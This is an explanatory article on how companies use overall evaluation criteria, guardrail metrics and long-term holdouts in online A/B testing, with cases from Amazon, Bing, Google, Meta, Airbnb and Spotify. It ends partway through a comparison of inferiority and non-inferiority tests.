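# Overall evaluation criteria and guardrail metrics: can a set of measures keep companies from launching changes that only look good?

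## How companies choose product changes by experiment

A company uses an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), often a weighted combination of several measures, to judge whether an experiment on its product succeeded. A guardrail metric need not improve, but it must not get worse by more than a set amount for the company to launch the change. The OEC and the guardrail metrics together make up a metric portfolio. Companies that run websites and apps use these portfolios to decide which changes to a search page, a feed or a checkout to release to all their users.

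Most of these experiments are A/B tests. The company randomly assigns users to the current product or to a variant, a proposed version of it, and compares how the two groups behave. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their textbook on the method, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) list Airbnb, Amazon, Google, Netflix and Uber among the companies that run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's experimentation team, said in an interview for Lenny's Podcast, *The ultimate guide to A/B testing* (2023), that Microsoft was running 20,000 to 25,000 a year in 2019.

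Companies test so much because their staff are bad at guessing what will work. Most variants that enter a test should therefore lose. In the same interview, Kohavi gave failure rates of about two thirds for ideas tested across Microsoft, around 85 percent at its search engine Bing, and 92 percent for some 250 experiments on search at Airbnb. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) collects similar figures from other firms, including a report that Netflix considers 90 percent of what it tries to be wrong.

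### From random assignment to a launch decision

In an A/B test, software turns each user's identifier into a pseudo-random number that determines the user's group, so the same person sees the same version on every visit. Engineers usually expose a small share of users first, in case the new version has a serious bug, and then move to an even split. They log what people in both groups do and compute metrics from the logs. Because the two groups use the product over the same days, a holiday or a competitor's sale affects both alike, and any difference between their metrics comes from the change or from chance.

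Without random assignment, a comparison can make something harmful look beneficial. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of Office 365, Microsoft's subscription software, where customers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often. This happens because heavy users encounter more errors and crashes and also have more reason to keep subscribing.

Suppose, with invented results, that a shop tests a new checkout page on 242,000 visitors, half in each group. In the control group, which sees the current page, 6,050 people buy something, or 5.00 percent. In the other group 6,353 do, or 5.25 percent. The difference is 0.25 percentage points, and chance alone would produce some difference. The analyst therefore computes a confidence interval, the range of true effects compatible with the data at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. For two purchase rates p₁ and p₂ and groups of n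 people each, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

which here comes to about 0.09 points. The interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, from 0.07 to 0.43 points. Zero lies outside it, so the analyst calls the gain statistically significant, and the company launches the page if no other metric stands in the way.

The group size in this example comes from a workshop in *A/B Tests* (Kohavi, 2023). With about 121,000 people in each group, a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 5 percent to 5.25 percent. The chance of detecting a real effect of a given size is called the test's power. For the same power, the number of users needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so to detect a rise from 5 percent to only 5.05 percent, the shop would need 25 times as many visitors, or about three million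 in each group.

Even a well-powered programme produces some false winners. When a variant has no effect, a 95 percent interval still excludes zero in 5 percent of tests, and in half of those the variant looks like an improvement. Suppose 8 ideas in 100 work, a figure loosely based on Airbnb's success rate. Tests with 80 percent power will detect about 6.4 of them, but 2.3 of the 92 ideas with no effect will also appear to win. Roughly a quarter of the apparent winners would then be worthless.

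With only 7,000 people in each group, the interval around the shop's quarter-point difference would widen to about −0.5 to +1.0 points, and power would fall to about 10 percent. Kohavi simulated 10,000 tests at that level of power, each with a true gain of 5 percent. About nine in ten found nothing significant. The significant results showed an average gain of 19.3 percent, nearly four times the true gain, and none was smaller than 12.8 percent. These tests could reach significance only when chance inflated the measured gain, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

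Tests with low power can also miss harm. Kohavi's example is the American rule that lets drivers turn right at a red light. An early study of 20 intersections counted 308 accidents before the change and 337 after it. The sample was too small to distinguish that 9 percent rise from chance, and the investigators concluded that the turn posed no significant hazard. Later analyses that pooled several studies estimated that 60 percent more pedestrians and twice as many cyclists were being hit. A company makes the same mistake if it launches a change just because a weak test found no significant damage. Some companies, including Spotify, therefore use non-inferiority tests, which require evidence that any damage is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

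### Amazon's email programme

An accurate test can still favour the wrong variant if it measures the wrong thing. When Kohavi worked at Amazon, one of his teams sent automated marketing emails, such as notices of new books by authors a customer had bought before. The team judged each email by the revenue from purchases people made after clicking through it. Sending another email could add to this revenue but never reduce it, so the team sent more and more, and annoyed customers began to unsubscribe.

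Amazon first tried a limit on frequency, under which a customer could receive one email every so many days. Kohavi recalled that this created a scheduling problem the team could not solve, since a mediocre email today might block an excellent one tomorrow. The team then changed the measure itself and put a price on annoyance. A customer who unsubscribes is one whom Amazon can no longer reach by email, so the analysts estimated how much future revenue each unsubscribe cost and subtracted it. *Trustworthy online experiments* (2024), a practitioner's summary of the textbook, sets out the resulting formula, which in slightly fuller notation is

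OEC = (1/n) × Σᵢ (revenueᵢ − uᵢ × L)

Here n is the number of people who received the campaign, revenueᵢ is what recipient i spent after clicking, uᵢ is 1 if that recipient unsubscribed and 0 otherwise, and L is the lifetime value lost with each unsubscribe.

In an invented example, a campaign to 100,000 people brings in $2,000, or 2 cents per recipient, and 900 people unsubscribe. If L, the loss from each unsubscribe, is $3, the total loss is $2,700 and the OEC is −0.7 cents per recipient. A second campaign to another 100,000 people brings in $1,200, but only 150 people unsubscribe, a loss of $450, so its OEC is +0.75 cents. The first campaign scores higher on the old measure, but its negative OEC means Amazon would have done better not to send it.

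Kohavi told Lenny's Podcast that the estimate of L for the real programme was only "a few dollars", yet more than half of the campaigns turned out to have a negative value. The finding led Amazon to change the unsubscribe link so that by default it removed a customer from only one family of emails, such as those about authors. Each unsubscribe then cost the company less.

The repair depends on L, which the experiment does not provide. In the invented example, the first campaign breaks even when L is $2.22, so an analyst who put L at $2 would have approved it. The penalty also counts only people who click the link, so it misses customers who start to ignore everything from Amazon or think a little less of the shop. That loss is part of the product's unmeasured quality, which is whatever matters about the product that no metric in the portfolio records.

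### What an overall evaluation criterion has to do

The term "overall evaluation criterion" comes from Ranjit Roy's 2001 book on the design of experiments, a field that developed in agriculture and manufacturing. Kohavi and his co-authors brought it into online testing, notably in a 2009 survey of experiments on the web. Their textbook cites Roy's advice to select a single metric, using a weighted combination of several objectives if necessary. The reason is partly organisational. Kohavi and Longbotham note that an experiment very often improves one important metric and hurts another, so somebody has to decide how much of a loss in one is acceptable for a given gain in the other. A company that sets these weights beforehand cannot choose its favourite metric after seeing the results.

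*Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) sets out three conditions for the criterion. The company must be able to measure it within the test, which usually lasts a week or two. It must be sensitive enough to move when a change makes a real difference. It must also predict long-term value causally, so that changes that raise the criterion tend to raise long-term value too. In earlier conference slides, *Online Controlled Experiments* (2016), Kohavi also wrote that the criterion should be hard to game.

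Obvious candidates tend to fail at least one of these conditions. Profit is easy to measure, but a shop can raise it this month by putting up prices and lose its customers next year. Netflix's business depends on keeping subscribers, so retention is close to its real goal, but retention takes at least a month to observe and barely moves in a single experiment. According to Kohavi, Netflix chose to measure streaming hours sorted into bands instead. The bands matter because an extra hour from someone who watches a few hours a month does much more for retention than an extra hour from someone who already watches 50 a week. Such a substitute is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is slow or hard to measure. An OEC is nearly always a proxy, which is why it can be used within two weeks.

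A company can build a composite by rescaling each component to run from 0 to 1 and then assigning weights. The weights are business judgements, and Kohavi advises a team that cannot yet agree on them to keep two or three separate metrics for a while. He warns against using many more, because a team with 10 or 15 targets gives up on all of them. He calls this the Otis Redding problem, after the singer's line about being unable to do what ten people tell him to.

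### Guardrails and the rest of the scorecard

Few metrics belong in the OEC, but analysts compute many more. Bing combined four metrics into its OEC and listed about 2,000 others on a typical experiment's scorecard. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) sorts the metrics that Microsoft's teams use into four classes by their role in the decision.

Analysts look first at data quality metrics, which show whether the experiment ran correctly. If it did, they turn to the OEC metrics to see whether the variant succeeded. They then check guardrail metrics, which do not clearly indicate success but which the company does not want to harm significantly. A fourth class, local feature and diagnostic metrics, helps explain why the OEC moved. One example is the share of people who click on a particular box on a page.

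A metric that covers only one part of a product is a poor basis for deciding whether to launch a change. Microsoft's news site MSN once moved a block of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, and the block's click-through rate (clicks divided by views) fell by 40 percent. The rate fell even though the move had worked, because clicks on the block rose by 74 percent while views rose by 200 percent. Clicks on the page as a whole stayed flat and revenue went up. Teams are more tempted to make the opposite error and launch a change that helps only their own part of a page, because they can nearly always gain clicks there by taking them from a neighbouring part.

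Page load time is the standard example of a guardrail. Almost any new feature adds some code to a page and slows it slightly, so Microsoft's teams tolerate small delays and generally refuse large ones. Revenue can also be a guardrail when a change has some other purpose, such as making a page easier to read. In the OEC's weighted sum, a large enough gain in one component can outweigh a loss in another, but breaching a guardrail can stop a launch however large the gain.

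When a change breaches a guardrail, the company still has to work out what the breach means. In another MSN experiment, links on the home page opened in a new browser tab, and the page's average load time rose by 8.3 percent. Dmitriev and colleagues traced the rise to a change in the mix of page loads being averaged. With the old design, people returned to the home page with the back button, and it reloaded quickly because the browser had stored it. With new tabs, the home page stayed open, so those fast reloads disappeared and the slower first loads made up more of the average.

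Besides guardrails, which protect the business, companies use data quality metrics to check whether an experiment's results can be trusted. The most useful is a check for sample ratio mismatch, a split of users that differs from the planned one by more than chance would plausibly explain. Kohavi's 2016 slides describe a test designed for an even split that ended with 821,588 users in one group and 815,482 in the other. Chance would produce an imbalance that large less than once in 500,000 tests, even though the larger group had only 50.2 percent of the users. Some fault had added or removed users unevenly, and such users are rarely typical. When MSN raised the number of rotating pictures at the top of its home page from 12 to 16, engagement appeared to fall, and the new version also had slightly too few users. The extra pictures had made the keenest readers so active that MSN's filters misclassified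 them as automated programs and removed them from the data. Once analysts restored those readers, the new version was clearly better.

Practitioners sometimes call the check for sample ratio mismatch a guardrail too, but failing it calls for a different response. A manager may accept a real slowdown in page loading in return for some benefit, but no one can use the results of an experiment with a sample ratio mismatch until someone has found the fault.

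### Selection and its side effects

Any organisation that chooses by numbers is exposed to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. The law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. People trust a proxy measure because it has moved together with the goal across past changes. Once a team's success depends on the proxy, the team looks for whatever raises it, and some of what it finds will not serve the goal. Kohavi imagines a manager who learns that 2 percent of searches in a shop return nothing and assigns a team to reduce the figure. The easy way is to return something, however irrelevant, and he shows a real search for "brochure paper" on an Amazon service that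 brought up toilet paper. The same thing can happen by accident. A ranking bug at Bing once raised both searches and ad revenue by making the results worse.

The other problem arises even when the metric is the right one. James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006. When a company picks the option with the highest noisy estimate, that option will on average perform worse than estimated, because luck contributed to its high score. The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose the shop tests checkout pages that all perform exactly like the current one, each against its own control group of 121,000 people. The best of 10 such pages will show an average gain of about 0.14 percentage points, the best of 100 about 0.22, and the best of 1,000 about 0.29, which is more than the gain that justified a launch in the earlier example. A second test on new users will expose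 this kind of error, because the luck in the first test won't carry over. It won't protect against Goodhart's law, because a variant that exploits a gap between the proxy and the goal will score just as well the second time.

Companies fix such gaps in a metric portfolio one at a time, usually after somebody has noticed them. Amazon put a price on unsubscribes after it had begun sending customers too much email. A Microsoft team improved the program that indexes files on Windows computers and saw better search results in offline tests. Only in a live experiment did the team discover that the new version drained laptop batteries, and it then had to consider battery use in the next design. Learning this way was fast enough when people produced the ideas. In 2016 Microsoft was finishing about 300 variants a week, and Kohavi reported that its testing system could have handled more, since the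 limit was the engineers' ability to code new ideas. AI systems can now supply both the ideas and the code, and AI agents already propose and test changes at YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou. A portfolio built to catch the failures that people foresaw may miss others when there are thousands of variants and people thought of very few of them.

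## Bing and Google search: keeping ad revenue from outweighing users

A search engine that sells ads beside its results can earn more when those results get worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's Bing that gave some users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were more relevant compared with the results.

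These effects were enormous, since a successful change at Bing usually improves a key metric by only 0.1 to 1 percent, according to *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The two metrics also matched the main long-term goals of Bing's executives, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. A team that took the result at face value would have had good reason to make the search engine worse on purpose.

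Both goals make sense over several years, because people who like a search engine come to rely on it. But dissatisfied users have hardly any time to leave during a two-week experiment. Bing's analysts needed an OEC that could distinguish extra searches by satisfied people from those by frustrated people.

### Breaking down the number of searches

Bing's share of searches is the number of distinct queries on Bing divided by the number on all search engines. An experiment at Bing can measure only the first of these numbers, which Kohavi and colleagues write as a product of three terms:

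queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends once the user has been inactive for 30 minutes.

Users per month cannot be part of the OEC, because the company decides how many users each group gets. In an even split, a good variant and a bad one end up with about the same number of users. Bing's team assumed that a better search engine would attract more users over time, but an A/B test could not check this.

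A fall in queries per session can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing it only if people still complete their tasks. Queries per task would be a better measure, but Bing could not easily tell from its logs where one task ended and the next began. The same ambiguity arises when a search engine buys ads to attract visitors. If it bids for the ads that lead to the longest sessions, it may be paying to send people to mediocre pages where they have to keep searching.

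That leaves sessions per user, which an experiment can measure and which should go up, since satisfied users come back more often. Bing made it a key component of its OEC. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users of the current version average 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries. Users of a variant with worse results average only 9.8 sessions but need 2.3 queries in each, or about 22.5 queries. Total queries rise by 13 percent, while sessions per user, which reflects whether people want to return, falls by 2 percent.

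Users remember bad results. At that time, Bing reused the same groups of users for successive experiments, and analysts traced some baffling results to what a group had experienced in the previous experiment. After one 47-day experiment ended, its two groups continued to differ in sessions per user for about three weeks. In another experiment, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and the affected groups had still not fully recovered three months later. A two-week test would record only the first part of such a loss.

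### Site links in a fixed amount of space

Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should still try to raise revenue, but without reducing engagement metrics such as sessions per user. A test of a new ad format shows how this worked in practice. The format added site links, which are extra links under an ad that lead straight to particular pages on the advertiser's site. Users could see more about where an ad would take them, but the links also made each ad taller and pushed the ordinary results down the page. Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, recalls that revenue rose while user metrics got worse, probably because of the extra space.

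Bing then lowered the average number of ads per search to make up for the extra space the new format took. The format still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year, and the user metrics no longer suffered. *A/B Testing at Scale*, Dmitriev's slides on Microsoft's experiments, gives the criterion as revenue, with the ads limited to the same average number of vertical pixels. About three ads with site links fit in the space of four without them.

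Because of the limit on ad space, a team can't raise revenue simply by covering more of the page with ads and has to earn more from the same space, for example by making each ad more useful. Amazon had to put a monetary value on each unsubscribe for its email formula, but Bing could hold ad space fixed and avoid the difficult task of estimating the harm from pushing a search result further down.

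But the height of an ad measures only part of the harm it can do, because a misleading ad takes up no more room than an honest one. Because the limit applied to an average, Bing could also still crowd some searches with ads if it showed fewer on others. To catch these harms, Bing depended on its engagement metrics, and the most reliable of them was very hard to change.

### A measure that hardly moves

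Sessions per user goes up when a change helps users and down when it harms them, but it isn't sensitive enough for an OEC. According to Dmitriev's slides, it "almost never moves" in Bing's experiments.

*Seven Rules of Thumb* calls sessions per user Bing's north star metric, meaning a slow, high-level measure that a company treats as closest to its real goal. To illustrate how little it moves, the paper assumes that measured effects on it spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25 percent. An apparent gain of 2 percent would then be eight standard deviations from the average, and the sensible response would be to look for a bug. Real gains do occur, as when Bing tested a defence against malware that inserts extra ads into search pages. The test covered 3.8 million users whose browsers ran code that altered the page. Blocking the alterations made people come back more often and raised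 annual revenue by several million dollars.

One reason for the metric's insensitivity is that longer tests barely help. The width of a confidence interval for a percentage change is roughly proportional to

CV / √n

where n is the number of users and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the metric's standard deviation divided by its mean. In most tests n grows as more people visit, CV stays about the same, and the interval narrows. With sessions per user, frequent visitors accumulate sessions while newcomers arrive with just one, so the standard deviation grows faster than the mean and CV rises. Kohavi and colleagues tracked the ratio at Bing for 31 days and found that it changed by less than 10 percent. To narrow the interval, Bing had to put more users into the test each day, and even Bing has only so many.

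As a hypothetical example, if sessions per user had a coefficient of variation (CV) of 2, a test would need about 63 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 0.1 percent change. With a CV of 0.5, a metric would need about 4 million per group.

Dmitriev lists several ways to detect smaller effects with the same traffic. Analysts can leave out users who never encountered the change, or cap extreme values. They can also adjust for what each person did before the experiment, which removes some of the variation between users. Or they can switch to a more sensitive metric. At Bing, the session success rate, which measures how often people find what they came for, is more sensitive than sessions per user and helps predict it. Sessions per user is itself a proxy for the long-term value of a satisfied user.

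Losses too small for any single test to detect can add up. Fifty launches that each reduced sessions by 0.1 percent would reduce them by nearly 5 percent in total, although each would probably have looked harmless. Companies can detect the total with a long-term holdout group, a set of users who go without new changes for months or years. When Dmitriev prepared his slides, Bing kept 10 percent of eligible users in such a group and replaced the group once a year. Facebook has one too. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes using it as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

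A holdout group measures many launches together, which makes their combined effect large enough to detect but doesn't show which launches caused the harm. It also misses anything that the company's metrics for the group don't capture. The longer it runs, the less typical its members become, because the people who remain differ from the average user.

### How Google measured ads blindness

Google's search ads group wanted to measure how a single change, such as showing more ads, affects users' responses over months. It was concerned about ads blindness, in which people become less inclined to look at ads or click on them. The opposite, a growing willingness to click, is called ads sightedness. In *Focus on the Long-term*, Greg Linden (2022) explains that showing more ads can cause blindness because the search engine has to include weaker ones, so average quality falls and people learn that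 the ads are not worth their attention.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why they could not measure how more ads slowly change users' behaviour simply by running an A/B test for several months and comparing the groups. The immediate effect of showing more ads is usually much larger than the slow change, and this immediate effect drifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Even a small drift can hide the slow change. The team tried to correct for the drift with statistical models and found this basically impossible.

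To measure how extra ads affect people's later clicking, Google shows one group more ads than another for some months, then shows both groups the ordinary page. If the groups were alike at the start, which Google checks by comparing them before the test, any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

This design gives no answer until the test is over, so the team added another. Google identifies users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. One group of cookies gets the extra ads every day of the study. Each day, Google also draws a fresh group from a large pool that normally gets the ordinary page, and gives it the extra ads for that day only. On day 60, users in both groups see equally crowded pages, but those in the first group have seen them for 60 days in a row. If users in the first group click 5 percent less often on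 the ads they see, the difference measures how much 60 days of crowded pages have changed their habits.

The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, and exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted the movement reasonably well. The curve can be written as

learned change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

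where L is the change in clicks per ad once users have fully adapted and τ sets how fast they adapt.

In a simple model using this curve, the long-term effect of a change on revenue is its immediate effect multiplied by the effect of learning. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra ads raise revenue by 4 percent before users adapt, that L is −6 percent and that τ is 60 days. After two weeks, people click only about 1.2 percent less, and revenue is still up by 2.7 percent. After two months, the gain has disappeared. Revenue eventually settles about 2.2 percent below where it started (1.04 × 0.94). A company that decided after two weeks would have launched a change that loses money from the third month on.

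Google could not run a study of about three months for every proposed change, so the team used its finished studies to build a model that predicts the learned effect from metrics available within a short test. Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), finds that the learned effect depends on the quality of the ads people have viewed or clicked before, measured by the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. The predictions gave Google an OEC for short experiments that accounted for long-term effects.

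In 2011 Google changed the auction that determines which ads appear and in what order, to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked. On smartphones the learned effects were strong, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They considered whether the effect might come from a peculiarity of long-lived cookies, since many people delete theirs, but thought this unlikely. There would be no reason for ad quality to predict such a bias, and larger changes in what people saw had produced larger changes in behaviour.

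Linden concludes that most websites show more ads than would maximise their long-term profit, because few of them measure these effects. This is plausible for sites that people use every day. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments that LinkedIn ran on its home page feed to investigate this possibility. A site whose visitors seldom return loses less, since most of the ad blindness it causes will reduce clicks on other sites' ads.

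### Meta's search for long-term gains

Google's model predicted the long-term effect of changes that engineers had already thought of. Meta has gone further and built a system that also chooses what to test. Like many companies, it ranks the items in a feed by a score of the form

score = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + x_d f_d

where each f is a prediction, for example of how likely a person is to comment on a post, and each x is a weight that engineers can adjust. Every set of weights is a possible variant. Ten weights with only five settings each would give almost ten million of them.

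Meta uses Bayesian optimisation to search so many possibilities. A statistical model predicts how every combination of weights would perform, assuming that similar weights give similar results, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The system then tests a batch of combinations, commonly 8 to 64, whose predicted results are either promising or very uncertain. It updates the model with the results and picks another batch.

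This takes too long if each batch needs several weeks, and shorter tests can pick the wrong winner. In *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025) show an experiment at Meta in which the best of three variants on the first day was no longer the best a week later. They address this by running a long experiment alongside a series of short ones. The long experiment tests a range of variants for about two weeks, while the short ones run one after another for a few days each and test variants selected by the model. The model uses data from the long experiment on how early results relate to later ones to predict the later results of variants tested only briefly.

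A simplified example in the paper has a single setting that runs from 0 to 1. Early results are best at about 0.15 and later results at about 0.6, so a search guided by early results alone would settle on too low a value. With a few long-term measurements, the model finds the better setting.

Feng and colleagues report that the method cut experiment time by more than 60 percent and has led to over 30 major launches a year. In one case it improved ranking while saving more than two megawatts of computing capacity. In each of their four simulations, two of them built on data from Meta's experiments, the method found better variants than ordinary sequential testing did.

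A more elaborate version of the model uses many short-term metrics at once. Adding metrics carelessly can make predictions worse than using none, so this version learns each metric's weight from the long-term data and shrinks the weights of uninformative metrics towards zero. Meta has also cut the short experiments to four hours. When they last a few days, someone often reconsiders the goals and trade-offs before the next batch, but at four hours the system runs without human intervention.

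Feng and colleagues write that first-time users at Meta often leave out some of the metrics that a search must not harm. An engineer who asks only for better video quality, for instance, may get a system that uploads every video at high quality even over poor connections, so that many uploads fail. Meta has responded by advising its engineers and giving them better tools for weighing several goals. The advice and tools help mainly with harms that somebody can name in advance.

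The "long term" in this work is also only about two weeks. If users adapted at the pace assumed in the earlier advertising example, only a fifth of the learned effect would have appeared by then. Meta's method makes it easier to predict whatever the long experiment measures, but a company that wants to know the effect after three months still has to run an experiment for three months.

### When the short term stops predicting the long term

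Bing, Google and Meta all made their fixes after people had recognised a problem, as Amazon did with its penalty for unsubscribes. The predictive models at Google and Meta also depend on a relationship between short-term and long-term results that analysts learned from past variants.

Such a relation carries over to a new variant under two conditions. The short-term metrics must capture everything through which the variant affects the long-term outcome, and the relation between the two must be the same as it was in the earlier data. Statisticians call short-term measures that meet the first condition surrogates. If Y is the long-term outcome and S the short-term metrics, it amounts to

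E[Y | S, new variant] = E[Y | S, current version]

In words, once an analyst knows the short-term results, it should make no difference to the forecast which version produced them.

In Google's research, the quality of ads predicted how users would respond to a fairly large class of changes to which ads Google showed. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the user interface much harder to model and left them out. A design that makes ads look more like ordinary results can change how people treat them without altering the relevance of any ad or the quality of the page behind it, so the metrics in the model would miss much of the effect.

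Bing encountered a similar problem when a new kind of feature made a simple measure of search success misleading. The measure counts a search as successful if the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, point out that this works in many situations but fails when the search engine answers a question directly, such as what time it is in Rome. The user gets the answer without clicking, so the search counts as a failure.

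Bing responded by testing its metrics on old experiments. The person who ran each experiment and a panel of analysts reviewed everything they knew about it, including user studies and feedback, and labelled it good or bad for users. Bing could then judge a proposed metric by whether it moved in the direction that matched the label. Bing deliberately included experiments in which the existing metrics had been wrong. Dmitriev and Wu acknowledge that any such selection is biased, and they advise checking new metrics on a random sample of experiments too. However, even a random sample contains only the kinds of change that Bing had already tried.

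Standard checks on a predictive model can hide this limitation. A common check leaves out some past studies, fits the model to the rest and measures how well it predicts the ones left out. Hohnhold and colleagues had few studies, and several tested similar changes. If one study of a slightly higher number of ads is left out, the model may still be fitted to another that is nearly the same. They warn that the check can then seriously overstate how accurate the model will be on new data. Meta avoids part of the problem by learning a separate relation for each set of adjustable weights, where every new variant lies among others it has tested, but a newly written feature has no similar tested variants around it.

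There is good evidence that short tests are reliable for ordinary changes. Kohavi and colleagues looked for Microsoft experiments in which a statistically significant effect reversed because users had got used to a change or tired of it, and found none. Significant effects more often grew in the same direction, and apparent trends in the first few days were mostly noise. Dmitriev reports that Bing ran several long-term experiments and observed "small to no changes". *Seven Rules of Thumb* likewise describes fading novelty as uncommon and occurring mainly in recommendation systems. For example, when LinkedIn changes how it suggests people to connect with, clicks rise at first because the suggestions are different, then fall as members run out of people they know.

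Bing's experience is consistent with Google's. Google deliberately varied the number and quality of ads, which people see repeatedly and can learn from, while many other website changes give them little to learn. The absence of reversals is also weaker evidence than it seems, because significant effects on sessions per user are so rare that there are few chances to see two opposite ones. A more sensitive metric can keep rising while users grow less satisfied, as revenue did during the Bing bug.

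How far a company can rely on short tests therefore depends on how closely its variants resemble changes whose later effects it has measured. A system that adjusts the weights in an existing ranking formula stays close to those changes. But a system that writes new features may not stay close to them, and the company would need new long-term studies to learn whether its metrics still predict later effects. Google's studies took about three months each. At the rate Microsoft was testing in 2016, 300 variants a week, a company would test about 3,900 more variants before the first study was finished.

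## Airbnb and Spotify: rules that block or escalate a launch

When an experiment's metrics conflict or are inconclusive, a company needs a rule for deciding whether to launch. Airbnb escalates a change that breaches a guardrail to people who may still approve it. Under Spotify's stricter rule, the system recommends a launch only when the experiment provides evidence that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than an agreed amount.

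### Airbnb's three guardrails

Airbnb's teams have different goals, such as raising bookings or detecting fraud, and a change that helps one team can set back another. PostHog's *Guardrail metrics for A/B tests, explained* gives the example of a bookings team that tried leaving the house rules off the checkout page. Bookings rose, so the team had succeeded by its own metric, but review ratings fell.

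Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara described the company's remedy in an engineering post, "Designing Experimentation Guardrails", which InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) summarises. Airbnb can apply three checks to each metric it wants to protect, and it calls these checks guardrails too. Let d be the measured percentage change in the metric, SE the standard error of that measurement and t the escalation threshold. For a metric that should not fall, a change passes if

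- impact: d > −t
- power: SE < 0.8 × t
- statistically significant negative: d + 1.96 × SE ≥ 0

The 0.8 factor is an example that a company can adjust. The last line assumes a 95 percent confidence interval. Airbnb escalates a change that fails even one of the checks it has applied.

The impact check catches large measured losses, while the significance check catches small but statistically significant ones, which makes it useful for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue. For example, if SE is 0.1 percent, a measured fall of more than about 0.2 percent leads to escalation even when t is 0.5 percent.

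The power check requires a team to collect enough data for the impact check to be informative. Suppose t is 0.5 percent and SE is 0.4 percent, the highest the power check allows. A harmless change would then show a fall of more than 0.5 percent about 11 percent of the time, and a change that truly lowers the metric by 1 percent would show one about 89 percent of the time. If SE were 1.5 percent, those rates would be 37 percent for the harmless change and 63 percent for the harmful one, so escalation would be a poor guide to which changes were harmful.

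Even with plenty of data, Airbnb can miss a loss of t or more. If a change truly lowers a metric by exactly t, the measured loss will exceed t only half the time, because chance is as likely to raise the measurement as to lower it. The rest of the time, Airbnb will miss the loss unless the significance check also covers that metric.

Many experiments include only some of Airbnb's users. One that covers a tenth of them collects data ten times more slowly, so after the same number of days its standard error is about 3.2 times larger. To let such experiments finish in a similar time, Airbnb can raise the threshold as coverage falls. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of users, keeping the duration constant would require

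t(c) = t₁ / √c

where c is the share of users in the experiment and t₁ is the threshold for an experiment on everyone. A threshold of 0.5 percent at full coverage would become about 1.6 percent at a coverage of one tenth.

This is reasonable for a change that will only ever affect that tenth of users, because a 1.6 percent loss among them lowers the company-wide figure by just 0.16 percent. But ten such changes, each for a different tenth, could together lower it by 1.6 percent without any of them crossing its threshold. If a small trial comes before a launch to everyone, the higher threshold allows about three times as much harm from a single change.

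When a change fails a check, the affected teams and other stakeholders review it and decide whether it should go ahead. Airbnb runs thousands of experiments each month, according to PostHog. InfoQ reports that about 25 a month went to review, and that reviewers stopped roughly 5 and let the other 20 proceed.

The small number of escalations suggests that most experiments had much smaller standard errors than the power check requires, or that many never reached the checks. If 1,000 experiments a month barely met that requirement on a single metric, more than 100 would go to review by chance alone. Four in five escalated changes went ahead, which is harder to interpret. Reviewers may have found most of the losses spurious or worth accepting for the gain, or they may have been reluctant to stop a colleague's project.

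Human review also becomes harder as the number of experiments grows. At the same rate of escalation, a company running a hundred times as many experiments would have 2,500 to review each month. Kuaishou's automated system reduces the load by blocking changes that cause severe losses and escalating only those that cause moderate ones, according to *AgentX* (2026).

### Evidence of harm and evidence of safety

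Airbnb's impact and significance checks look for signs of harm, and a change passes if they find none. Spotify's preferred test puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to launch. The company first sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening of a guardrail metric that it will accept. If the margin is m, the change passes only if

d − 1.96 × SE > −m

or in other words, if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies above −m.

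Spotify's *Lesson 1*, part of its training material on experiments, gives an example in which purchases per visitor fall by 0.2 percent after a change, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.3 percent. The interval includes zero, so there is no evidence of harm under an inferiority test, which is a test for a significant worsening. It also lies entirely above −1 percent, so the change passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 percent.

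The two tests can disagree when an experiment has fewer or more users. The table below keeps the measured effect at −0.2 percent and rescales the interval.

| Users, compared with the original example | 95% interval | Significant harm? | Harm shown to be under 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | −5.2% to +4.8% | No | No |
| One quarter | −1.2% to +0.8% | No | No |
| The same | −0.7% to +0.3% | No | Yes |
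| A hundred times | −0.25% to −0.15% | Yes | Yes |

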